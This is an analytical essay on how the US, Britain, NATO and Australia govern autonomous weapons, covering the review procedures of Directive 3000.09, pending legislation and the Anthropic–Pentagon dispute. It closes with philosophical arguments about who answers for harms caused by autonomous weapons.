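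Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on intentions and procedures. A homing missile that locks on after launch qualifies if its crews follow tactics that make it likely only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The chair of the Geneva talks took a different approach, judging a system by what it can do. The American wording leaves some room for a programme office to describe a capable weapon as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. Two rules limit this. A weapon with an intended autonomous mode needs the review even if it also has a semi-autonomous one, and commanders may not use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval.

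Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first defends a base, ship or vehicle with people aboard against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. A warship's missile defences are an example. The second defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. To be exempt, both kinds must have an operator supervising them and must engage only equipment. The third uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review, and their design must allow for human judgement.

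The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It covers software inside a weapon system that finds targets and ranks them for an operator, but a separate program that sends a list of targets to a headquarters probably falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal would need to limit which software counts, since strikes also depend on maps and weather forecasts.

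### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's main rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines technical terms such as "state transition matrix" but not this phrase.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Having a human in the loop usually means that a person approves each target before the weapon fires. The directive does not require this, since it sets out how to get approval for autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can engage targets without further operator input. It does not require live supervision either,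 since it treats operator-supervised weapons as only one type of autonomous weapon.

The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch the weapon, which is closer to the text. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the yearly US defence policy act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who takes the phrase to mean broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can then operate by itself. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

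Other clauses make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. Its interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the weapon's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The example of the families beside the armoured carrier shows how much these clauses leave open. The staff had set the drone's rectangle the evening before, and nobody could recall the drone in flight. One reviewer could cite the directive to reject this arrangement because nobody could exercise judgement when the danger appeared, while another could cite it to accept the arrangement because the staff had exercised judgement when they drew the rectangle.

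Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The armed force that wants the weapon also judges what is appropriate, as with "context-appropriate" in Geneva.

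### Two reviews and three signatures

A weapon that is not exempt must pass one review before formal development begins and another before fielding. Fielding means any operational use, including use of a prototype, so calling a drone experimental does not let an army use it in war without the second review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the finished system, its interface and the training allow it |
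| Failures and interference | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and a monitoring regime can detect changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Ethical principles for AI | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
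| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, officials must also verify that the weapon is designed to operate only within its intended time and area, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review, they check that operators have adequate training and an interface they can understand.

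A system needs three officials' signatures before development and three before fielding, and any one signatory can block it by refusing. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, sign at both stages. The third signature comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

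Most of the evidence in the table concerns assurance, while the demonstration of human judgement tests oversight. Accountability gets less attention. The directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit the technology and data sources, and it restates the duty of those who authorise or operate a weapon to take appropriate care. It has no procedure for investigating a mistaken strike and does not expressly require a weapon to store the images and commands an investigator would need.

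It also sets no pass mark. Testing must give "sufficient confidence", and officials must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may exist in other documents. Without those figures, an outsider could not say whether a drone that mistakes one farm lorry in fifty for an army vehicle should pass.

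An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially enough to take it outside the earlier approval. Moving the invented drone from dry summer fields to snow would probably require new reviews, if the earlier approval covered only dry ground and someone recognised the change as substantial.

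In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them, so one official's refusal is not always final. The waiver covers only the senior reviews. The requirements for testing, legal review and a design that allows human judgement still apply, but no panel of senior officials checks the results before the weapon goes into use.

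### What the working group does

The 2023 revision created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which has no connection with the three international groups under the Political Declaration. Its members come from the offices responsible for policy, acquisition, research, law, AI and operational testing, and from four parts of the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving military personnel.

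The group prepares the senior reviews by coordinating the interests of the department's offices. If a military service asks, the group also advises whether a planned weapon needs senior approval and what problems are likely to come up in a review. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw the group as a clearinghouse, useful mainly because programme managers had found the earlier process hard to follow.

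The group cannot approve or refuse a weapon, and the directive does not require it to look for weapons that a service should have submitted. A service that wrongly considers its drone semi-autonomous has no reason to ask for advice. The department is supposed to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, so an auditor could check the decision later, but the directive does not require the department to send these documents to the group.

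### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, in which case an earlier law requires it to brief Congress's defence committees on any change within 30 days.

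The memorandum's stated aims are to keep up with AI and to ensure that the armed forces adopt systems that respect the chain of command. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That desire gives them good reason to be careful with weapons that might miss or hit their own side, but less reason to be careful with weapons that work as designed and harm civilians.

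Other decisions by the department have favoured speed. In a strategy memorandum of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027 and that its mission is to rapidly build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Neither decision changes the directive, but the three officials who sign will have more weapons to review and less time for each.

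### What Congress has already required

Congress has so far regulated military AI mainly by demanding information through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the department can attach a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department need not send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the stated period.

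Section 1533 of the same act created the Cross-Functional Team for AI model assessment and oversight. The department's chief digital and AI officer leads it, and its members include information officers, acquisition executives and AI officers from the combatant commands. The team must produce:

- a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses, covering performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles
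- guidelines for evaluating models the department may use in future
- governance structures for developing, testing and deploying models, and ways for offices to work together on them
- levels of assessment that depend on the risk of the final use
- a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses

The department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team and has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. It must complete its assessments of major AI systems by 1 January 2028. This work could cover the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and systems used only for research or testing are excluded. A targeting program used by forty analysts would not have to be assessed by the deadline, even if many strikes depended on it.

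Congress set no performance thresholds and did not define "governance structures". Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly sensible because figures written into a statute would soon become outdated, but they warn that vague terms and long deadlines make it hard for Congress to judge the team's progress. The act does require the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone.

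### The defence bill for 2027

The bill for fiscal year 2027 could turn parts of the directive into law. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the version its members reported in June and the one the House of Representatives passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day. The committee's short announcement does not mention autonomous weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on a "test and evaluation repository", but this belongs to the department's centre for test resources and may not be the store of incident reports that senators had proposed. The clauses below come from the June and July texts, so they show what legislators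 wanted before the final negotiations and should not be read as law.

The Senate committee's June text went furthest. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it kept the directive's phrase about appropriate judgement and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces the added phrase to Senator Mark Kelly. Systems would have to allow supervision, let operators intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection.

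Those records would be the audit trail that the directive lacks. The committee also wanted a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because if an operator aborts an attack on a tractor, there is no wreckage to investigate, but the same error may kill someone on the next flight. NOTUS reported that the department would have to report incidents to Congress and share details of its safety tests. The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions, though the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

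Much of this language came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on the risk to life if they fail. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The bill does not explain what a person must do differently at Level 2.

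The proposal would require personnel to monitor deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently, which the directive does not. Approvals would expire after three years, and weapons that had previously gone without review could need one. The defence secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, but only after finding it safer and more reliable than a supervised alternative and giving Congress 30 days' notice. Any one of the congressional defence committees could block the exemption by objecting.

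In another respect the bill is weaker than the directive, which requires three approvals each time. Under the bill, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone would verify a weapon, after consulting the Vice Chairman before fielding. The Under Secretary, whose job includes promoting new technology, would therefore become the main person able to refuse a weapon.

The House committee's shorter version gave the department a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying which commanders or operators were responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. This addresses accountability directly, because two headquarters could no longer each claim that the other had approved the invented drone's mission.

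Horowitz favoured putting the central role of people into law. A statute has the advantage that the department cannot quietly revise it. But Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, observed that a policy on this technology can be outdated six months after it is written. Basumallik and colleagues suggest an expiry date of one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit the subject. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the legislative efforts in July but found that important gaps in civilian protection remained.

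### Britain, NATO and Australia

The British Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including decision-support software. Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation's projects apply the ministry's ethical principles. Throughout a system's life, project teams assess its risks and gather evidence about its data, design and testing. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. A separate 2022 ministry policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

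The British rule makes one person in each organisation responsible, while the American directive requires approval from a few senior offices. A named officer closer to the work may know more about a system and will be easier to question afterwards. But that officer also belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and may find it harder to refuse than an under secretary would.

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to help members apply the alliance's principles of responsible use. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard that would let companies and military institutions check their AI projects against those principles. NATO planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO set the wider aim of a shared network for testing, evaluating,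 verifying and validating AI. A certificate could save one ally from repeating another's tests, provided it stated the system's operating limits. The board brings together national representatives and does not decide whether a member state may field a weapon.

Australia described its "System of Control" to the UN expert group in a 2019 paper. The paper treats control as a series of decisions that starts with design and testing, continues through legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting, and ends with evaluation after use. Officials or commanders can stop a weapon at several of these points. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the defence department's science organisation published in 2021, adds checklists, a risk matrix and a plan in which contractors show how they will meet legal and ethical requirements. It offers these as tools, not as government policy.

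| Rule | Who must approve | Evidence required | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, weapons needing senior review | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman, before development and again before fielding | Plans for testing, then results; demonstrated human judgement; legal review | Any of the three, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review |
| US Directive 3000.09, exempt weapons | Officials in the ordinary acquisition process | Testing, operator training, legal review | The same officials |
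| Coons and Reed's bill of June 2026 (not law) | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Much as in the directive, renewed every three years | The Under Secretary; congressional committees for some unmonitored weapons |
| British JSP 936 | A person whose seniority depends on the risk | Risk assessment; evidence on data, design and testing | The person asked to accept the risk |
| NATO review board | Nobody at NATO level for national weapons | Planned certification against NATO's principles | Each member state for its own forces |
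| Australian System of Control | Different officials and commanders at each stage | Testing, legal review, training, evaluation after use | Whoever holds authority at that stage |

All these rules place the power to refuse inside the armed forces or their ministry, except for the role the American bill gives congressional committees.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI can also try to limit its use. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and by February 2026 the disagreement over contract terms had become public. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

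Anthropic's condition on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which three officials may approve an autonomous weapon. A developer has some grounds for such a condition because it knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. An engineer who states that a drone is unfit for use over snow limits its use in the same way. Anthropic's condition on surveillance had a different basis, since the objection would stand even if a model were very good at surveillance.

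The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker will not alter or restrict it during an operation. The department also told NOTUS in a statement that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command. On this view, the people who answer for a strike should decide which lawful tools to use, and an unelected company should not overrule them. This is a strong argument about who should have authority, but it does not address whether a given model is reliable enough for the task, which the Pentagon's own testers would still have to establish.

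In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both decisions and reports that the majority accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

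The rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes and legal questions. Both courts examined how the government may treat a supplier that insists on limits, and neither had to decide whether Claude was fit to select targets. The appeals ruling makes it riskier for a company to insist on limits. NSPM-11 weakens suppliers further by ordering the department to quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors so that it can replace a vendor that objects.

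Coons and Reed's bill would forbid the department to use lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, or to use AI to monitor people in the United States without a warrant, except where other laws permit it. It would also forbid letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. These limits would apply whichever company supplied the model, and legislators would answer to voters for them. The limit on weapons would be looser than Anthropic's condition, since "appropriate" judgement can be exercised before the weapon is launched.

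### What the rules reveal about practice

A published directive is good evidence of what a department has told its staff to do. An investigator can use it to ask whether a particular weapon had its two reviews and who signed them. The public cannot learn from it how many weapons have gone through review, how many of them the officials have refused, or how often the Deputy Secretary has granted a waiver.

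Even if the department published the number of reviews, a small number would be hard to interpret. The services might be building few autonomous weapons, or they might be classifying many as semi-autonomous or defensive. A record without refusals could mean that weak proposals never reach the senior officials, or that the officials approve whatever they receive. An outsider would need the documents behind the exemptions, which stay inside the department.

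The reports and notices to Congress should help, but they go to committees that may not publish them. Even simple administrative facts can be hard to confirm. The 2026 defence act also ordered the department to set up a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI by 1 April. Three months later, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of whether it had done so. The act did not require an announcement, so the lack of one is not evidence of a breach. Auditors have to check whether armed forces follow their rules. Even when a weapon has passed every review, testers still have to establish whether it will work.

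## Arguments about who answers for what a weapon does

National rules name the people who must approve a weapon, but they do not settle whether it would be fair to blame one of those people when the weapon kills someone it should not have. For about twenty years, philosophers have argued over whether a weapon could become so autonomous that it would be unfair to blame anybody. Campaigners have taken up the idea. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, observe that Human Rights Watch credited one version of the argument in its 2012 case against such weapons.

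### The argument for an accountability gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people already assign responsibility for machines. The operator answers for a machine that behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that does not. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. This division works because the operator knows what to expect. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery may behave in ways that no manual could describe. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross and one day steers itself into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

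Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft directed by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear who should face one here.

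Together the two papers support an argument in six steps:

1. A just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes, above all those of civilians.
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control and foresee.
3. Programmers cannot control or foresee everything that a learning or self-directing weapon will do.
4. Neither can the commander who sends it into action, or an operator who depends on what it reports.
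5. Blaming the weapon itself is pointless, because nobody can punish a machine.
6. Some deaths will therefore have nobody who can fairly answer for them, and it is wrong to use a kind of weapon that typically causes such deaths.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and wants moral practice and the law to adapt. He does not call for a ban, whereas Sparrow concludes that such weapons are unethical.

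Sparrow defends the first step as a minimum of respect for the people killed. He writes that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that make it normal for nobody to be at fault.

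His defence combines two demands. The first comes from relatives who want to know what happened and why, and someone could owe them that explanation without having done anything wrong. The second is for a war crimes trial, which determines whether someone is guilty. Several of the replies below meet the first demand much better than the second.

### What programmers and commanders can fairly answer for

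Sparrow gives two reasons for not holding the programmer responsible. If the manufacturer has warned buyers that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take over the responsibility. And if the weapon learns from experience, blaming its makers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Neither reason excuses a careless manufacturer, as he acknowledges. A warning must also be specific to transfer responsibility. The maker of the hypothetical drone tested it only over dry summer ground. If the manual did not say so, the officer who flew it over snow had not been warned.

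The comparison with grown children fits only machines that keep learning in use. An army can avoid that problem by freezing the software before launch. Frozen software can still be hard to inspect. Matthias points out that people can find out what a trained neural network will do only by running test cases through it. But this is a reason for the maker to test more, and the maker can then answer for the quality of the tests.

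Armed forces usually prefer to place responsibility on the officer who orders the weapon's use. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target and answers for the decision to fire. Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails for a weapon that truly chooses its own targets. The officer's orders would influence but not determine what it did, so the officer might go to prison for a decision the officer did not make. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

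Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the case of child soldiers. Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants in the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa, are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Leaving a learner driver alone with the car keys is negligent for the same reason, since the learner is nearly competent but not competent enough.

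This argument is convincing when commanders use a weapon that they know, or ought to know, is unfit for the task. It is less convincing when a careful commander's well-tested drone makes one rare mistake, because Kony and the negligent driving instructor, unlike this commander, did not take reasonable care.

Simpson and Müller accept that a gap remains here, and they explain it using what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must have. Suppose engineers must build a bridge to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because making it strong enough would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere.

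For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product met its tolerance level. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand, one hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that limit. Similarly, if a government had allowed the drone to mistake up to one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one, investigators would need the results of many flights, not just the death of one lorry driver, to tell whether the drone exceeded that rate.

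Simpson and Müller give public authorities the duty of deciding how much risk the army may impose on civilians, who never agreed to that risk and gain nothing from it. An outsider could check whether a government has met this duty by asking for the required error rate, the date it was set and the name of the official who set it. A government can publish detailed rules without publishing that rate, as the American directive illustrates.

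Sparrow concedes that existing weapons resemble artillery. The invented drone does too, because it compares images with what its software has learned about military vehicles and does not weigh the burden of guarding prisoners. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and contends that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption, and that autonomous weapons are not morally objectionable in principle. Whoever is right about future machines, the harder problem with present ones is that many people each make a small part of the decision. One officer buys the drone, another accepts the test results, a staff draws the rectangle and someone else orders the launch.

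Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that military hierarchies already distribute responsibility, so we should look for it along the chain of command and need not find a single culprit. But when responsibility is spread over ten people, each person's share can be too small for them to feel or for a court to act on. An army that relies on this reply should be able to list every decision that shaped an attack and name one person responsible for each.

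### Punishing machines and volunteering for blame

Sparrow thinks docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to spare lives. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the premise that there is nothing to gain from punishing a machine. Even if that challenge succeeds, destroying a drone does not correct the staff officer who drew its rectangle or compensate a victim's family. States in the Geneva talks have in any case agreed that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

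Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose instead that a person of high military or political standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The agreement makes the person responsible for a death even if they have no causal connection to it, and the prestige of the office compensates for the risk. Champagne and Tonkens admit that blaming someone in this way is usually scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair. They do not endorse the weapons.

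The proposal guarantees that there is someone to blame, and a minister who expects to go to prison for a drone's mistakes has a strong reason to refuse a bad drone. But agreeing to take the blame gives the minister no control over the attack. A court that punished the minister would still not know whether the software, the operator or the staff was at fault, and the people who had made the mistake might feel safer from punishment. In most legal systems a person cannot volunteer to be guilty of someone else's crime, so the minister would have to accept something else, such as resignation or a duty to pay.

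Britain requires a sufficiently senior person to accept a system's risk. This rule resembles this proposal, although accepting a risk is not the same as agreeing to bear the consequences. An auditor could test whether such an arrangement is real by looking for evidence that the person signed before the first flight, that the document stated the known error rates above the signature, and that the person could have refused.

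### Five kinds of responsibility

The six-step argument uses "responsible" to mean several things that courts and armies treat separately. A person can be blameworthy without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation even when no soldier has committed a crime.

| Kind | What an accuser must show | The dairy lorry hit over snow | The families killed beside the armoured carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
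| Moral blame | A person did wrong, could have acted otherwise, and knew or should have known of the danger | Probably, for whoever sent the drone beyond its tested conditions without checking | Probably, for the commander, if civilians on the road were foreseeable |
| Individual criminal liability | The accused committed a defined crime with the required state of mind | Doubtful; the operator took a risk but did not mean to hit a civilian | Probably not; nobody knew the families were there |
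| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime, and a superior with effective control knew or should have known and failed to prevent or punish it | Only if the operator's decision was a crime | No, because no subordinate committed one |
| State responsibility | The conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations | Probably; the army launched without a basis for judging the danger to civilians | Arguable; the army had left itself no means of calling off the attack |
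| Administrative discipline | A member of the armed forces broke an order or neglected a duty | Yes, if orders confined the drone to tested conditions | Only if the rules required a means of recall |

The answers in the table are judgements about invented facts, and a lawyer could dispute several of them, but they show that criminal law is the hardest standard to meet. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and it makes attacking civilians a war crime only if the attacker intended to direct the attack at them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness in some cases. Under that standard, the operator who let the drone attack despite an unclear picture would be most at risk, although other people had chosen the place, the season and the software.

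*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains why a government cannot settle who answers for what a weapon does by simply declaring someone liable. Some forms of civil liability require little more than having caused the harm, but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A conviction without them would be unfair and hard to obtain.

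The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to stop or punish the crimes of people under them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not make its commander liable for what it does. The commander may still be guilty of a crime of their own, for example if they send a drone into a crowded town knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

The state is the best candidate to hold responsible when no individual is at fault. Under the general law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and a claimant does not have to identify a guilty soldier. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would answer, but the claimant must still show that the state broke a rule, and the rule on precautions requires only what is feasible. An army that tested well,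 trained well and made a reasonable mistake may owe the dead driver's family nothing under international law. Families also usually depend on their own government to bring a claim.

Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining a company works only because the people behind it lose money. When a state pays compensation, taxpayers bear the cost, and the officers who chose the drone may never notice. Discipline affects those officers most directly. It can end a career over a neglected checklist without proof of a crime, but only if the army has written the right checklist and is willing to enforce it.

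Because the unit in the ambulance example wiped the drone's memory, it would be very hard to prove that any particular person bore moral, criminal or command responsibility. The attack would still be attributable to the state, but a claimant might struggle to show whether it resulted from an order, carelessness or an unavoidable error. The clearest offence might be the disciplinary one of destroying records, if the army had ordered the unit to keep them.

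### Accountability as a duty to explain

In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave an influential definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional body. Bovens was less sure that the general public counts as a forum, which can demand explanations but has no formal power to judge or punish.

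This separates accountability from blame. An officer who explains an attack fully and persuades the forum that it was a reasonable mistake has been accountable, even if nobody is punished. It also separates accountability from control. Orders and regulations direct what soldiers do, but they create accountability only when someone has to justify their conduct to a body that can respond.

Under Bovens's definition, the accident that nobody could have prevented need not leave an accountability gap, because somebody can still explain who chose the drone, what the tests had shown and why the risk seemed acceptable. If the relatives hear that explanation, it would meet part of the demand Sparrow makes on their behalf. But a secret military inquiry could satisfy every part of the definition without the relatives hearing the explanation.

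An investigator could check the relation by choosing one strike and asking whether a named body outside the unit can summon the people who planned it, obtain the drone's records and impose a penalty. In the ambulance example, even a forum with full powers would fail, because each headquarters says the other is the actor and the forum has no record to contradict either. A forum could also question and punish a junior operator who never had a real choice. Ruling that out requires an account of what it means to be in control.

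### Control that tracks reasons and traces to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that being present, or "in the loop", is not enough for control. A person may be able to influence one part of a system but not the part that matters morally, or may have too little information to do more than push a button when a light comes on. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when they act from a process that responds to reasons, even if those actions have causes. For example, a driver who would brake on seeing a child is in control of the car even when no child appears.

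Applying this to machines gives two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that one can trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

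Tracking does not require live supervision. A weapon without a video link could satisfy it in a stretch of sea where no civilian could appear. The drone that destroys the carrier beside the resting families fails the condition, because the families' presence was an overwhelming reason not to attack and nothing in the arrangement could respond to it.

Testers could check tracking by changing one morally relevant fact and leaving everything else the same. They could park the carrier alone, then with dummies of a family beside it, then with a white flag on the turret, and record whether the drone and its crew behave differently. Such a test would show whether the system reacts to civilians, but not whether it gives them the right weight against military advantage, because nobody has agreed what that weight is.

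An examiner could test tracing by asking the responsible person, before launch, which civilian vehicles the drone most often confuses with military ones, in what weather it does so, and what happens if the link fails. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also treats knowledge of the weapon as the first basis of control, and lists poor training and an incomplete understanding of the system among the ways of losing it. But "at least one person" is a low requirement, because an engineer a thousand kilometres away might pass the examination while the officer who draws the rectangle would fail it. An army should therefore question the officer.

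### Oversight in layers

Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum argued in 2021 that accounts of human control had mostly covered one operator and one machine. Their framework adds the institutions around them. Its three layers are the technology, the people working with it, and the governance of both, and each layer has controls before, during and after deployment. Control is the power to direct a system or a person, and accountability is the duty to explain afterwards. Oversight connects the two, because a body that monitors how control works can demand the explanation.

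The framework can locate a gap more precisely than the six-step argument does. If the drone keeps no record that anyone can interpret, the gap is technical. If the record is good but the operator never learned enough to explain the decision, the gap is between the person and the machine. If the operator can explain everything but no institution has a duty to ask, the gap is in governance. The three researchers applied their framework to the instruments the Dutch armed forces already used and found at least two gaps in how these would cover autonomous weapons.

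An auditor can use the nine boxes as a checklist, writing in each the name of a procedure and the office that runs it. An empty box is evidence of a gap, but a filled box is much weaker evidence that there is no gap, since the procedure may not be followed in practice.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think the search for control is a mistake, because a weapon that needs constant supervision is slower than its enemy and fails when the enemy jams its link. Sparrow also expected these weaknesses to push armies towards full autonomy. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes treating the machine somewhat like a subordinate under "mission command", a practice in many Western armies where junior leaders are told what to achieve and why, and decide for themselves how to do it. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts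 on its own within them.

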